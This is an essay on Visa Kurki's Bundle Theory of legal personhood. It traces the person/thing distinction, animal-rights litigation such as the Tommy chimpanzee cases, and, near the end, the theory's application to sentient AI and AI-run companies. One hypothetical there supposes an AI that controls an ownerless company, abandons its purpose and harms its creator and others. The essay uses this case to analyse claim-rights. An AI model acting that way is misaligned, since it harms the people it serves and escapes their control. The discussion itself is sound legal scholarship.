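# Visa Kurki's theory of passive legal personhood, from animals to sentient AI

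## Legal persons, rights and animals before Kurki's book

Visa Kurki is a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki who writes about legal personhood, the status that Western law gives to human beings and corporations. In *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), he set out to explain what that status is and left aside who or what should have it.

Before Kurki's book, most lawyers would have said that a legal person is anything that holds legal rights or duties, and that everything else is a thing. This account is more recent than it seems. Campaigns for the personhood of chimpanzees and rivers, and more recently of AI systems, have made it harder to defend, because someone has to explain what would change if they succeeded. Kurki's theory is a reply to this account.

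### Persons and things

Lawyers often trace the division between persons and things to Gaius, a Roman jurist who wrote a textbook, the *Institutes*, in about 160 AD. Gaius divided the law into persons, things and actions (roughly, lawsuits and other ways of enforcing a claim). Kurki, in *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations* (2017), argued that this was a practical way to organise legal rules and probably not an attempt to classify everything that exists. The Latin *persona* primarily meant a role or an appearance, so Gaius's law of persons dealt with the statuses a human being could have in Rome: citizen or foreigner, free or slave, head of a household or under someone else's authority. Gaius discusses slaves under both persons and things, and he never writes that they are not persons.

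The stricter division came from Renaissance scholars who tried to organize Roman legal texts into a system. Kurki credits the first step to Hugues Doneau (1527–1591), a French law professor who reserved *persona* for an individual with a standing in respect of liberty, citizenship and family. The German jurist Hermann Vultejus then distinguished the human being from the person, and concluded that slaves were human beings but not persons. In the seventeenth century Leibniz made persons the subjects of rights and things their objects, though he allowed exceptions, such as bequeathing a bridle to a horse. Kant added the moral claim that persons have dignity, while things have only a price. The nineteenth-century German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny equated legal personality with the capacity to hold rights. John Austin, who had studied in Bonn, brought these ideas into English in lectures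 he began giving in London in 1829. He did not accept all of them, and used "person" for any human being, including slaves.

Bersani's *Persona, Homo, Res* (2024) independently supports this outline. Roman sources allowed a jurist to treat the same slave as a thing or as a person. Bersani finds that the distinction became stricter between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, as jurists developed the concept of a person in relation to the serfdom and slavery of their own time. Kurki suggests that Vultejus, in 1590, was the first to deny that slaves were persons, but Bersani quotes a 1588 edition in which François Hotman had already written that slaves have no *persona* and borrow their master's.

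This history removes one argument for the division, that Western law has always sorted the world this way. It doesn't make the division a bad one, since a Renaissance scheme may serve as well as a Roman one.

### The Orthodox View

Kurki calls the usual account of legal personhood the Orthodox View. It is a family of definitions, and *Legal Personhood* (2023) distinguishes the main ones. On the rights-or-duties version, a single legal right or duty makes its holder a person. On the rights-and-duties version, a person must have both, which excludes infants if they cannot bear duties.

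The capacity version, dominant in the civil-law countries of continental Europe, reverses the order. The legal system must first give an entity the capacity for rights before the entity can acquire any. "Capacity" here means a legal status, not a mental ability. A newborn has this status, but a slave in the United States before the Civil War lacked it, however capable, and so could not make a contract that a court would enforce. Hans Kelsen, the Austrian legal theorist, held the more radical view that the legal person is simply the set of rights and duties that the law attributes to a human being, and is entirely distinct from that human being.

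If we know only that an entity is a legal person under these definitions, we know very little about how the law treats it. The definitions also depend on an account of what a right is, and philosophers of law disagree about that.

### What it takes to hold a right

Discussions of legal rights usually start with Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, an American jurist who pointed out in 1913 that lawyers use the word "right" for several different relations. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a claim-right, which consists in the duty Maria owes him. Arguments about animals are mostly about rights of this kind. If Jane can see her neighbour's garden from her house, she has a right to look at it, but only in the sense that she does no wrong by looking. The neighbour has no duty to let her see it and may put up a tall fence. Hohfeld called this second relation a privilege, and most writers now call it a liberty.

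Two rival theories explain what makes Ali the holder of the claim-right. According to the will theory, he holds it because he controls Maria's duty, since he can insist on payment or let her off. According to the interest theory, he holds it because her duty serves his interests, since being paid is normally good for him. The theories agree about adults like Ali but disagree about infants. Everyone owes a baby a duty not to hit it, and that duty serves the baby's interests, so the baby has a right under the interest theory. Under a strict will theory it has none, because it cannot enforce or waive the duty. The same reasoning applies to a dog protected by a cruelty law.

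Some will theorists, including H. L. A. Hart, allow a representative to exercise the holder's rights, as Stucki and Kurki (2020) note in *Animal Rights*. Such a theory could admit animals, provided that someone can go to court in the animal's name. Some interest theorists, meanwhile, require more than an interest. Joseph Raz held that a being can have rights only if its well-being is of ultimate value, meaning that it matters for its own sake, or if it is an artificial person such as a company. He did not think that animals met this condition, but an interest theorist who thinks they do will reach the opposite result from the same definition.

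### The definitions in court

In late 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation that litigates for animals, began asking New York courts for writs of habeas corpus on behalf of chimpanzees. Habeas corpus lets a person challenge an unlawful detention, so the petitions required a court to decide whether a chimpanzee is a person. One petition concerned Tommy, a chimpanzee in Gloversville. The organisation wanted the court to enlarge the common-law meaning of "person", and did not allege that Tommy's owners had broken any statute on keeping wild animals.

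In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2014), five judges of an intermediate appellate court refused to grant habeas corpus to a chimpanzee. Justice Peters, who wrote the opinion, gave two connected reasons. The first, from social contract theory, was that society extends rights to its members in exchange for their acceptance of responsibilities. The second was that "legal personhood has consistently been defined in terms of both rights and duties", for which Peters relied on *Black's Law Dictionary* and earlier cases. Corporations meet that definition because they bear duties. The court concluded that chimpanzees cannot have the right to liberty that habeas corpus protects, because they cannot bear duties or answer in law for what they do.

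A newborn cannot bear duties either. Peters replied in a footnote that some humans are less able than others to bear responsibilities, but that human beings "collectively" have that ability. This judges the chimpanzee by its own abilities but the infant by those of other humans. A rule that every human being is a person and no animal is might well be defensible, but it would not rest on the ability to bear duties.

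Judge Fahey pressed this objection in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2018), when the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, declined to hear a later appeal for Tommy and another chimpanzee. He wrote that nobody would think it improper to seek the writ for an infant child or a parent with dementia. He thought the lower courts' conclusion rested only on the premise that a chimpanzee is not human, but he still voted with his colleagues to refuse the appeal. Steven Wise, who had founded the Nonhuman Rights Project and acted for it in the case, also criticized the definition itself. His *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood* (2017) called the 2014 ground unprecedented and pointed out that many of the scholars whom the court cited define a person by rights *or* duties.

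Peters added that animals were not defenceless, and listed New York's laws against torturing them, abandoning them in public places, transporting them cruelly and impounding them without food. She distinguished these protections from a "rights paradigm". Twelve years earlier, Sunstein (2002) had listed similar protections in *The Rights of Animals* and called them rights. He argued that if rights are legal protection against harm, many animals already have them, and almost everyone believes in animal rights in that minimal sense. He acknowledged that this protection was limited. Only public prosecutors could enforce the state cruelty laws, and the laws largely exempted hunting, research and farming, at a time when Americans killed about ten billion animals a year for food.

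Matthew Kramer, the interest theorist who later supervised Kurki's doctorate at Cambridge, had already given the claim a theoretical basis. In *Do Animals and Dead People Have Legal Rights?*, Kramer (2001) distinguished beings that can hold legal rights from beings that actually hold some. He held that animals can have rights. Since he took rights and duties always to entail each other, whether animals actually have any depends, on his account, on which duties the law imposes for their benefit. In *The Five Freedoms of Animal Welfare are Rights*, McCausland (2014) similarly argued that the Five Freedoms, a welfare framework for farm animals that covers such matters as hunger, pain and fear, already function as a set of rights. The Five Freedoms are not a statute, so her argument concerns the structure of welfare standards more than what a court would enforce.

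At least one judge had used the same language while ruling against animals. In *Tilikum et al v. Sea World Parks & Entertainment, Inc. et al* (2012), People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals and several individuals sued in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California on behalf of five orcas, who were the named plaintiffs. They asked the court to declare that SeaWorld was holding the orcas in slavery, contrary to the Thirteenth Amendment. Judge Miller dismissed the case because the amendment protects only human beings. He added that this did not mean animals have no legal rights, and he quoted a federal appeals court's statement that animals "have many legal rights" under federal and state law, even though only humans have standing to sue over them. The remark was not needed for the result, and Miller offered no theory of rights to support it, but he saw no contradiction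 in a being having rights without being a person or being able to sue.

This remained a minority way of speaking. Stucki and Kurki report that the predominant legal opinion is that animals have no rights under existing law. Some objections concern how strong such rights are. Gary Francione, an American animal-rights lawyer, argued that as long as animals are property, courts will let other interests outweigh their supposed rights. Other writers object on principle that only legal persons can hold rights, so a welfare law cannot give an animal any, whatever duties it contains. This second objection applies the capacity version of the Orthodox View.

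### Kurki's papers of 2017

In *Why Things Can Hold Rights* (2017), Kurki attacked the link between rights and persons on which the objection relies. Most jurists agree that newborn children are legal persons and that foetuses are not. On the interest theory, foetuses hold rights, for instance against certain forms of abortion, so they are persons if holding a right makes one a person. On the will theory, newborns hold no rights, so they are not persons if persons must hold rights. Under either theory, the Orthodox View leads to a list of persons that most jurists reject.

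A jurist could keep the link between holding rights and being a legal person, and revise the list of legal persons. David Bilchitz, for example, holds that one legal right is enough to make an entity a legal person, and anyone who combines that view with Sunstein's must accept that many animals are already legal persons. Kurki instead gave up the link, in effect trusting the settled classifications more than the definition. He proposed that legal personality is a matter of degree and consists of separate but connected incidents, as ownership does. An owner normally may use a thing, sell it and keep others away from it, and can lose one of these powers while remaining the owner.

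If persons are no longer simply the holders of rights, "thing" needs a new definition too. In *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations*, Kurki examined three and chose the one in which a legal thing is something that can be owned. This definition distinguishes slaves from outlaws. Both lacked the standing of persons, but the law enforced the sale of slaves, whereas outlaws were merely outside its protection and were nobody's property. Another definition counts whatever is not a person as a thing, but that class includes quarks, numbers and bananas, which have nothing of legal interest in common, and "nonperson" is a clearer name for it. Roman jurists also used their word for "thing" to refer to rights and duties themselves, for which lawyers now have better terms.

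On this definition a thing can hold rights. South Carolina's slave code of 1740 imposed a fine of £700 on anyone who wilfully murdered a slave, whether their own or someone else's. Under the interest theory that protection gave the slave a right, which shows that a right may do little for its holder. An entity can also be neither a person nor a thing, as the outlaw was, or both, as a company is when it owns property and has owners of its own, though one can reply that shareholders own only the stock. Germany's civil code has stated since 1990 that animals are not things, but the rules about things still apply to them unless another provision says otherwise. Kurki still counts animals as things, because people can own and sell them, and he also holds that welfare laws give them rights. Whether they are also legal persons is a separate question, which he took up two years later with what he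 named the Bundle Theory.

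## Kurki's 2019 theory: animals hold rights but are not legal persons

Many countries have a statute that forbids causing animals unnecessary suffering. Kurki argues that animals already hold legal rights, and his argument requires little more than such a statute and the interest theory of rights. The harder part of his book explains why these rights do not make animals legal persons.

### From a welfare statute to a claim-right

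Such a statute puts everyone it binds under a duty not to make a dog suffer unnecessarily. The dog normally benefits when people perform that duty, because pain is bad for it. On the interest theory, a duty that typically serves a being's interests gives that being a right, so the dog holds a claim-right against everyone the statute binds. The right covers exactly what the duty covers, so if the law treats some painful practice as necessary, the dog has no right against it.

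This argument alone would also give rights to historic buildings, since a law against damaging them imposes a duty and damage is in some sense bad for them. Kurki therefore adds the condition that a right-holder must have ultimate value. *Beyond Dualism(s)* (Folková 2024) explains that the book combines Raz's view that only beings of ultimate value can hold rights with Kramer's view that sentient beings have such value. If a law protects a building for the public's sake, people owe the duty to the public rather than to the building. The beings that qualify as sentient include most vertebrates (dogs among them), human foetuses in the last trimester, and born human beings other than those with anencephaly, who lack most of the brain.

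A strict will theorist will reject the argument because of how it defines a right. Kurki's theory does not depend on refuting this view. He wrote in 2023 that will theorists who dislike calling an infant's protections "rights" are free to use another word. They could presumably do the same for a dog's protections.

Raz's denial that animals have ultimate value is harder to accommodate. Someone who agrees with him can say that cruelty laws impose duties concerning dogs but not owed to them. This disagreement is moral, so interpreting the statute will not settle it. Folková similarly says of the whole book that Kurki's account of what personhood consists of is analytical, but his account of who has ultimate value depends on a moral evaluation.

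Lawyers who hold the capacity version of the Orthodox View will object that the law has never given the dog the capacity for rights. Kurki replied in 2023 that this notion of capacity comes from private law, where it is useful because people acquire rights through contracts and other transactions. It is much less useful in criminal law. Under the interest theory, a legislature that makes it a crime to hit someone has already given that person a right, and declaring that the person "can hold rights within criminal law" would add nothing. Kurki also imagined a woman, Solveig, who can own property and make contracts but whom anyone may legally hit or kill. She has the capacity for rights in private law, but it would be strange to call her a legal person.

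### The discrepancy problem

If the argument about the dog succeeds, three statements that many lawyers would find plausible cannot all be true:

- Animals hold legal rights.
- Animals are not legal persons.
- Whatever holds legal rights is a legal person.

Kurki calls this kind of conflict the discrepancy problem. He keeps the first two statements and gives up the third, which is the Orthodox View in its simplest form.

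Kurki's reason for denying that animals are legal persons is methodological. He tests definitions of legal personhood against what he calls extensional beliefs, which are widely shared beliefs about who is or isn't a legal person. Fasel's review of the book, *Shaving Ockham* (2021), lists five of them. Living, sentient human beings who have been born are legal persons, and so are some artificial entities such as corporations. Animals and foetuses are not, and slaves were not. The last belief is that the legal personhood of adults of sound mind differs in legally relevant ways from that of infants and people with severe mental disabilities.

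The case of slaves creates a conflict under the will theory too. In the United States before the Civil War, slaves could appeal against criminal convictions. A slave who could choose whether to appeal held a right even by the will theory's standard, so adopting that theory does not resolve the whole conflict.

Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu (2021), in *Animals, slaves, and beyond*, object that Kurki's list is less neutral than he claims. They argue that a theory of personhood need not use a grossly immoral belief as a reference point merely because it was once widely accepted, as was the belief that slaves were not persons. They also argue that Kurki cannot establish the discrepancy without contestable value commitments. The first objection only slightly weakens Kurki's argument, since he could drop slaves from the list and the conflict over animals would remain. The second is stronger, because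 the claim that a dog holds rights depends on the dog's ultimate value. Anyone who denies that value can accept the other two statements without contradiction. Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu add that their criticisms do not affect Kurki's detailed analysis of personhood.

### The incidents of legal personhood

Under Kurki's Bundle Theory, a legal person holds a large number of particular rights and, in many cases, duties, which he calls incidents of legal personhood. An entity can lack some of these incidents and still be a legal person, just as someone can lack some of the incidents of ownership and still be an owner. Kurki divides the incidents of legal personhood into passive and active ones.

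The passive incidents do not require the holder to be capable of sophisticated action. Some are substantive and determine how other people and the state must treat the holder. These include "special rights", which arise from particular dealings between people, such as a contract. The rest are remedies, which determine what the holder, or someone acting for the holder, can do about a violation. The active incidents require agency. Legal competences allow the holder to manage its affairs without a representative, and what Kurki calls onerous legal personhood makes the holder answerable for what it does.

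Kurki's example of a purely passive legal person is an infant called Mari. The table compares Mari with a pet dog under an ordinary welfare statute.

| Type | Incident | Mari, an infant | A pet dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, substantive | Protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity | Yes, and strongly | In part: it has a right against unnecessary suffering, but its owner may confine it and, in many countries, have it killed painlessly |
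| Passive, substantive | Benefiting from special rights | Yes: others can make contracts in her name | No |
| Passive, substantive | Owning property | Yes | No, with a possible exception for pet trusts |
| Passive, substantive | Immunity from being owned | Yes | No |
| Passive, remedy | Standing in court | Yes, through a representative | Usually no |
| Passive, remedy | Suffering harms that tort law recognises | Yes | Usually no |
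| Passive, remedy | Status as a victim in criminal law | Yes | Usually no, although cruelty to it is a crime |
| Active | Legal competences, such as making contracts oneself | No | No |
| Active | Onerous legal personhood: responsibility in criminal law, tort law and elsewhere | No | No |

The difference between Mari and the dog is that Mari has all the passive incidents and the dog has part of one. Neither has any active incident, so the ability to bear duties, which the New York court relied on in Tommy's case, cannot distinguish them.

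Folková points out that Kurki sets no clear minimum number of incidents for legal personhood. He argues instead that the incidents belong together because they work together. If someone injures Mari, a representative can sue in her name, and Mari can own the compensation. Her protection against injury would be worth much less if, roughly like the dog, she had no standing and could own nothing.

Kurki's theory sets no minimum for legal personhood, but this gap matters little for the dog, which falls far short of any plausible minimum. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), the book's chapter on AI, Kurki writes that people "correctly" classify animals as nonpersons. He comes closest to setting a minimum when he discusses robots, which he thinks would probably be legal persons if nobody could own them and they had wide-ranging fundamental protections. The same two changes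 would presumably be enough to make a dog a legal person.

Ultimate value limits who can have the incidents of legal personhood, though it is not itself an incident. In the AI chapter, Kurki reserves purely passive personhood, the kind Mari has, for beings of ultimate value. He therefore argues that idols and rivers cannot hold claim-rights and so are not legal persons, whatever a legislature or court declares. The dog faces no such obstacle. A legislature could make it a legal person but has not.

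### How thin the existing rights are

Saskia Stucki, Kurki's co-author on animal rights, distinguishes simple rights from fundamental rights. Animals can be said to hold simple rights because of welfare laws, but they do not hold fundamental rights, which are strong, broad and properly enforceable. The dog's right is weak because the word "unnecessary" lets human purposes outweigh the dog's pain. It is also narrow, covering little beyond suffering, and usually nobody can go to court on the dog's behalf to enforce it.

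Some animals may have more than this. As Kurki noted in 2023, some US states allow people to leave money in a trust with a companion animal as the beneficiary. Lawyers typically treat a beneficiary's position as a form of ownership, so these animals arguably already own property. That would be a significant incident, because ownership tends to bring others with it. A beneficiary may have standing to enforce the trust and may be able to claim compensation if someone violates its property rights. But these trusts exist mainly out of concern for people's bonds with particular pets, and they help only animals whose owners have money to leave. Someone can still own a dog that has a trust, so the dog would have a few more incidents than other dogs but far fewer than Mari.

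Tommy the chimpanzee would have been another partial case if the court had granted him habeas corpus. In his 2019 book, as Fasel quotes it, Kurki argues that the writ would not have made Tommy a legal person without qualification, because his status would still have been "markedly different from the statuses of natural persons and corporations". Kurki thought it more accurate to call Tommy a legal person for the purposes of habeas corpus, or a subject of habeas corpus. A right to challenge his confinement would not have allowed Tommy to own property, for example, or to sue for an injury.

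This conclusion makes the petition easier to grant, because a court that accepts the Bundle Theory can give an animal one incident of legal personhood without granting the rest or finding that the animal can bear duties. But the Nonhuman Rights Project would win less than the word "person" suggests. *The Bundle or Cluster Theory of Legal Personhood*, a review in the *Journal of Animal Ethics*, likewise treats Kurki's idea of nonpersons with some rights as a challenge to Steven Wise and his organisation.

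### Fasel's objections

Fasel thinks that Kurki has misread Wise. Kurki presents Wise and Gary Francione as holders of the Orthodox View who believe that animals have no legal rights because they are property. Yet Wise wrote in 1998 that criminal statutes in some jurisdictions had "already created legal claim-rights" for animals. He wanted animals to have stronger rights, which he called dignity rights, such as rights to bodily integrity and liberty. Francione accepted in 1995 that a simple application of Hohfeld's scheme would give animals "all sorts of rights". But he denied that these were proper rights, which he understood as barriers that stop others from sacrificing the holder's interests for their own benefit.

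The quotations support Fasel, though he concedes that Wise is not always consistent. Wise also argued that Hohfeld's legal relations can exist only between legal persons, and Kurki had inferred from this that Wise denied animals any rights. Kurki published a rejoinder in the same issue of the journal *Revus*. A Bloomsbury reading list describes the exchange as a debate over thin and thick rights in the two men's theories. Even if Fasel is right about Wise and Francione, the Orthodox View has other adherents, including lawyers in continental Europe who learn the capacity version as students.

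Fasel next objects to the theory itself. He considers a simpler definition, the Fundamental Rights View, on which a legal person is a holder of *fundamental* legal rights. On this view, animals and foetuses are generally not persons because their rights are thin, and slaves were not persons for the same reason. Infants are persons because they have human rights, and corporations are persons because many legal systems give them certain fundamental rights, such as the right to property. The definition therefore fits all the beliefs that Kurki wanted to explain. Kurki had defended the complexity of his theory by saying that a simpler explanation is better only if all else is equal, and Fasel replies that all else is equal here.

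They are not quite equal, because much of the complexity is now in the definition of "fundamental". Fasel defines fundamental rights, roughly, as complex sets of legal protections for basic interests that competing interests cannot easily override, and that the holder or a representative can enforce in court. This already includes several of Kurki's passive incidents. It covers less of the active ones, so it allows for the difference between an infant and an adult but does little to explain it. Corporations are also an awkward case, because Kurki observed in 2023, while admitting that he was generalising greatly, that European corporations are typically not subjects of fundamental rights law. Still, on the narrower question of why a dog is not a legal person, Fasel's definition gives the same answer as the table above, and does so much faster.

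Fasel also doubts that there is a single bundle. He suggests that legal personhood may be a family of overlapping statuses with no one feature common to all, and he finds some courts that reason this way. In 2013 the Oregon Court of Appeals treated a horse as a "person" for the purposes of a rule that lets police enter property to protect persons from harm. In 2020 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court considered a citizens' initiative to give nonhuman primates fundamental rights. It found that the Civil Code's definition of legal persons does not govern every area of Swiss law, and that public law could accommodate rights for primates. Kurki keeps one concept because he thinks the incidents are functionally connected in Western legal systems. Fasel replies that this leaves open what the function of legal personhood is. He adds that Kurki's own description of Tommy as a legal person for the purposes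 of habeas corpus fits the pluralist view.

### Legal subjects and legal persons

In his 2023 account, Kurki concedes that the Orthodox View is easier to explain than the Bundle Theory and draws clearer lines between persons and nonpersons, whereas his own concept has fuzzy boundaries. He also acknowledges that in German, French and Spanish law, the usual synonyms for "legal person" can be translated as "subject of rights", so it sounds contradictory to say that a dog has rights but is not a subject of rights.

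Kurki's solution is to distinguish legal subjects from legal persons. A legal subject is anything that holds rights or duties in a legal system, and a legal person is a subject with a large enough share of the incidents. The distinction draws on the Polish legal theorist Tomasz Pietrzykowski, who has proposed that animals become "non-personal subjects of law" with a right to have their interests considered. For Kurki, animals are already legal subjects wherever welfare laws give them rights. The Orthodox definitions can then still describe legal subjects, while the Bundle Theory explains what a legal person is.

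An entity can also be a subject in one area of law and not in another. Mari is a passive subject of contract law because she can be a party to a contract that someone else makes for her, and Solveig is an active one because she can make her own. A dog is not a subject of contract law at all. But in Kurki's analysis, Finnish criminal law protects the interests of animals in a way that gives them rights, as it does for human beings, artificial persons and foetuses. So a dog is a subject of Finnish criminal law, though it can neither consent to an act that would otherwise be a crime nor be held criminally liable.

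This brings Kurki close to Fasel's pluralism, since both now describe an entity's status one area of law at a time. Fasel had already objected to an earlier version of the distinction, in Kurki's 2019 book, because it asks civil lawyers to separate two terms they have long treated as synonyms. The objection is fair as a point about usage, but the horse in Oregon gets the same protection whether lawyers call it a person for the purposes of one rule or a subject of that rule. Kurki reserves the word "person" so that someone who hears that an entity is a legal person can expect it to have most of the other incidents too.

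Kurki makes the same main claim in *Legal personhood and animals* (2025), a chapter in a research handbook on animal law. The chapter contrasts the Orthodox View with a substantive approach, on which animals may already have some legal rights without being "fully recognized as legal persons". The word "fully" allows for gradual change. Eva Bernet Kempers, whose work Kurki discussed in 2023, has described how this could happen without a court victory like the one sought for Tommy. Legislatures would gradually improve animals' legal position, and a declaration that animals are legal persons would come last, formally recognizing a status that had already developed.

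## Applying the theory to sentient AI

Kurki applied the Bundle Theory to AI in "The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences", the sixth chapter of his 2019 book. He wanted to structure the debate over making AIs legal persons without arguing for either side, and he began by separating three contexts in which the question comes up.

The ultimate-value context concerns whether an AI matters for its own sake and therefore deserves some of the protections that children have. It bears mainly on the fundamental protections, though Kurki thinks it may bear on all the other incidents of legal personhood as well. The responsibility context concerns harm, for example whether a self-driving car or a security robot could itself be liable for what it does. This requires onerous legal personhood, and also ownership if the AI is to pay compensation. The commercial context concerns whether an AI can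 buy, sell and make contracts, which requires special rights, ownership and legal competences.

Sentient AI falls mainly under the ultimate-value context, which gets about one page of a fifteen-page chapter. Most of the chapter is about commerce, where Kurki thinks his theory has the most to offer. In commerce he can also leave aside whether an AI experiences anything, because a company that signs a contract with an AI needs to be able to rely on it to keep the contract, and the AI could do that without feeling anything. But on Kurki's view, ultimate value depends on sentience.

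### The Robot Welfare Act

Kurki argues that if an AI has ultimate value, people can owe duties to it, not merely have duties that concern it. The AI can then hold claim-rights. Since passive legal personhood works through claim-rights, the AI could be a purely passive legal person, with a status like that of an infant or someone in a coma.

The argument depends on its initial moral assumption, which Kurki does not defend. He notes only that philosophers disagree about it, but he insists that it is a moral assumption. When David Gunkel, a philosopher who writes about robot rights, treated whether robots can hold rights as a question of fact, Kurki replied that it is "clearly a moral question in itself".

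Kurki then imagines a society where people worry about how humanoid household robots are treated, because they think the robots feel pain. The legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act, which prohibits certain gratuitous acts of cruelty towards the robots. If the robots have ultimate value, they now hold rights, for the same reason a dog does under an animal welfare statute. On the rights-or-duties version of the Orthodox View, they would also be legal persons, which Kurki finds as implausible for robots as for animals.

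The robots would probably become legal persons if they were no longer owned and had wide-ranging fundamental protections. Kurki's example is a law that treats an attempt to shut a robot down as attempted homicide. The table applies Kurki's list of incidents to both cases.

| Incident | Robots under the Robot Welfare Act | Robots after the two further changes |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity | In small part: a right against some acts of cruelty | Yes, and strongly |
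| Immunity from being owned | No | Yes |
| Benefiting from special rights; owning property | No | Kurki does not specify |
| Standing in court; suffering harms that tort law recognises; status as a victim in criminal law | No | Kurki does not specify, though a homicide normally has a victim |
| Legal competences; onerous legal personhood | No | Kurki does not specify |

Under the Act alone, the robots have roughly the same legal status as the pet dog. In Kurki's later terminology, they are legal subjects but not legal persons. After the two changes, they have only two incidents for certain, yet Kurki thinks they would "likely" qualify as legal persons. This fits poorly with his claim that the incidents belong together because they work together. An unowned robot without standing or property would depend on public prosecutors to protect it, and nobody could claim compensation on its behalf.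 Perhaps Kurki expects the missing incidents to follow, since a legislature that treated shutdown as homicide would be unlikely to refuse the robot a representative in court. Fasel defines a legal person more simply, as a holder of fundamental rights. If someone could enforce the robots' protections in court, that definition would explain Kurki's verdict more directly.

### AIs with no interests of their own

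Kurki thinks an AI without ultimate value can become a legal person only by bearing duties or exercising legal competences, such as making contracts. It may still hold claim-rights, but only on behalf of a project that humans have set up.

Kurki imagines a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript, with a single AI doing all its work. The AI has no personal stake in the manuscript, but as the foundation's administrator it has an interest in doing that work without interference, just as an indifferent human board member would. This interest comes from the people who thought the manuscript worth preserving, and it belongs to the role of administrator. If the foundation's rules require a new AI every five years, the old one therefore loses its claim-rights when it is replaced.

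Kurki uses two criteria, separateness and independency, to judge how far such an AI has a legal position of its own. Separateness is the extent to which the assets and debts the AI controls are distinct from its owner's, and independency is the extent to which it can make legal decisions that nobody else may cancel. A bank's trading software has neither, but Kurki would accept an AI as a legal person if it had complete and irrevocable control of a company with no owners. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern thinks American company law may already allow this arrangement.

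Kurki then asks what would happen if the AI in charge of such a company abandoned its purpose, perhaps because of a programming error, and began to harm its creator and everyone else. It would no longer be administering a human project, so the argument about the foundation would give it no claim-rights. Kurki still concludes that, as long as the legal system recognises the AI's contracts, it makes most sense to say that the other parties owe their duties to the AI, because there is nobody else they could owe them to. He adds that a legal system that allowed this would probably be making a moral error. The case is awkward for him because the AI has neither ultimate value nor a human project behind it, and it seems to hold claim-rights because the law treats it as holding them.

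### Can anything be a legal person?

Many writers think that more or less any entity can be a legal person if a legislature or court decides that it is. Kurki calls this the Anything-Goes View. Gunkel and Wales (2021) apply it to AI in *Debate*. They answer "unequivocally" that AIs can be legal persons, and they base this on how law works rather than on what an AI is.

Kurki replied in 2023 that this was asserted without argument. He asked whether a legislature could confer legal personhood on the sip of coffee he had taken at 5.35pm on 26 June 2022. It is hard to see what such a law would mean. Once we accept some limits, we have to work out where they lie. Kurki would limit legal personhood roughly to sentient beings, group agents (groups of people organised well enough to act as one), and possibly AI systems.

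The coffee example defeats only the claim that there are no limits on what can be a legal person. We know quite well what it would mean for a law to let an AI own money and sign contracts, so a defender of the Anything-Goes View could concede that coffee cannot be a legal person and still hold that an AI can.

Siltala (2021), in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*, defends a conventionalist position and sees no inherent objection to appointing a spokesman for a river or a rock, much as priests speak for an idol. Kurki answered that this depends on what exists. If the priests believe the rock has a will, it makes sense for them to treat it as a legal person, and a lawyer who describes their duties may have to talk as if it had one. A theorist who thinks rocks have no will can still analyse the arrangement differently. Siltala also asks why we need the concept of legal personhood, and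 recommends looking at the specific rights and duties the law allocates. For the Robot Welfare Act, this would give much the same information as Kurki's list of incidents, without raising the question of whether the robots are persons.

*Why cannot anything be a legal person?* (Banaś 2021) objects to Kurki's theory on the basis of legal positivism, the view that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what a legislature has enacted. On Kurki's theory, legal personhood ultimately rests on features that are not social, and Banaś thinks a positivist should find this suspicious. He would allow only pragmatic limits on who can be a legal person. *Ontology of Legal Personhood* (Banaś 2025) adds that Kurki gives no exact condition for legal personhood beyond the ability to hold claim-rights and perform acts.

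Kurki cited the earlier of these papers without answering it by name, but he answered the argument from positivism. He argued that a legislature may enact whatever its constitution allows, and the result is valid law, but scholars can still disagree about how best to explain that law. They have long disagreed in this way about whether corporations really exist or are reducible to the people in them. I find this a good answer as far as it goes, because it lets Kurki keep his limits without denying anyone's power to legislate.

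A Virginia statute gives small delivery robots on pavements the "rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Gunkel reads this as literally granting the robots rights. Kurki reads it as shorthand for applying the rules about pedestrians to them, and points out that the same part of Virginia's code refers to the rights of bicycles. The disagreement makes little difference here. A driver who ran over a robot would presumably have to compensate its owner, and the robots would not be legal persons under the Bundle Theory even if Gunkel were right that they have rights.

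The dispute matters more when nobody knows whether an AI is sentient. On the Anything-Goes View, a legislature could give the AI rights without finding out. On Kurki's view, the same law would be valid and people would have to obey it, but whether they owed anything to the AI for its own sake would depend on whether it was sentient, which the legislature does not control. Legislators in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin have proposed bills that label AI systems "non-sentient entities", according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. On Kurki's view, if an AI were sentient, the label would not take away its ultimate value, though it could keep courts from acting on that value.

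### Where AI differs from animals

Kurki ends his chapter on AI by acknowledging that many of its questions will have to be reconsidered if AIs ever become sentient. He does not discuss how anyone would find out whether they had. Few people doubt that dogs feel pain, so the argument about dogs is mostly about whether their pain gives them ultimate value. Whether an AI feels pain is itself in doubt. A language model learns to write about pain from texts by people who have felt it, so its reports of pain are weak evidence that it feels any. Skill at making contracts would not be evidence of sentience either, since it requires no feeling.

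If the household robots feel nothing, the Robot Welfare Act still binds everyone, but people owe its duties to the public or to nobody, as they do under a law that protects historic buildings. A legislature could therefore pass the Act as a precaution, without knowing whether it would give robots any rights.

In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026), an independent researcher with the AGI Rights Project, argues for going further as a precaution. In his view, because uncertainty about artificial consciousness is irreducible and the possible harms are serious, lawmakers should design institutions now, including a limited form of legal personhood. But his main concern is that nobody may be responsible for what autonomous systems do. That concern belongs to Kurki's responsibility context, in which an AI does not have to be sentient. Precaution might also justify treating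 an AI as if it had ultimate value, but it cannot make the AI a being to which people really owe duties.

Kurki does not address copies. A company can run the same model in thousands of conversations at once, and it is unclear whether the possible right-holder is the model, each running copy, or something else. Kurki cites Joanna Bryson's essay "Robots Should Be Slaves" as an example of opposition to moral status for AI. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson (2026) calls that essay early work. She now argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer, and that giving legal personhood to any artefact would therefore break justice and democracy. She connects this objection to copying by drawing particular attention to anything "manufacturable and quickly replicable".

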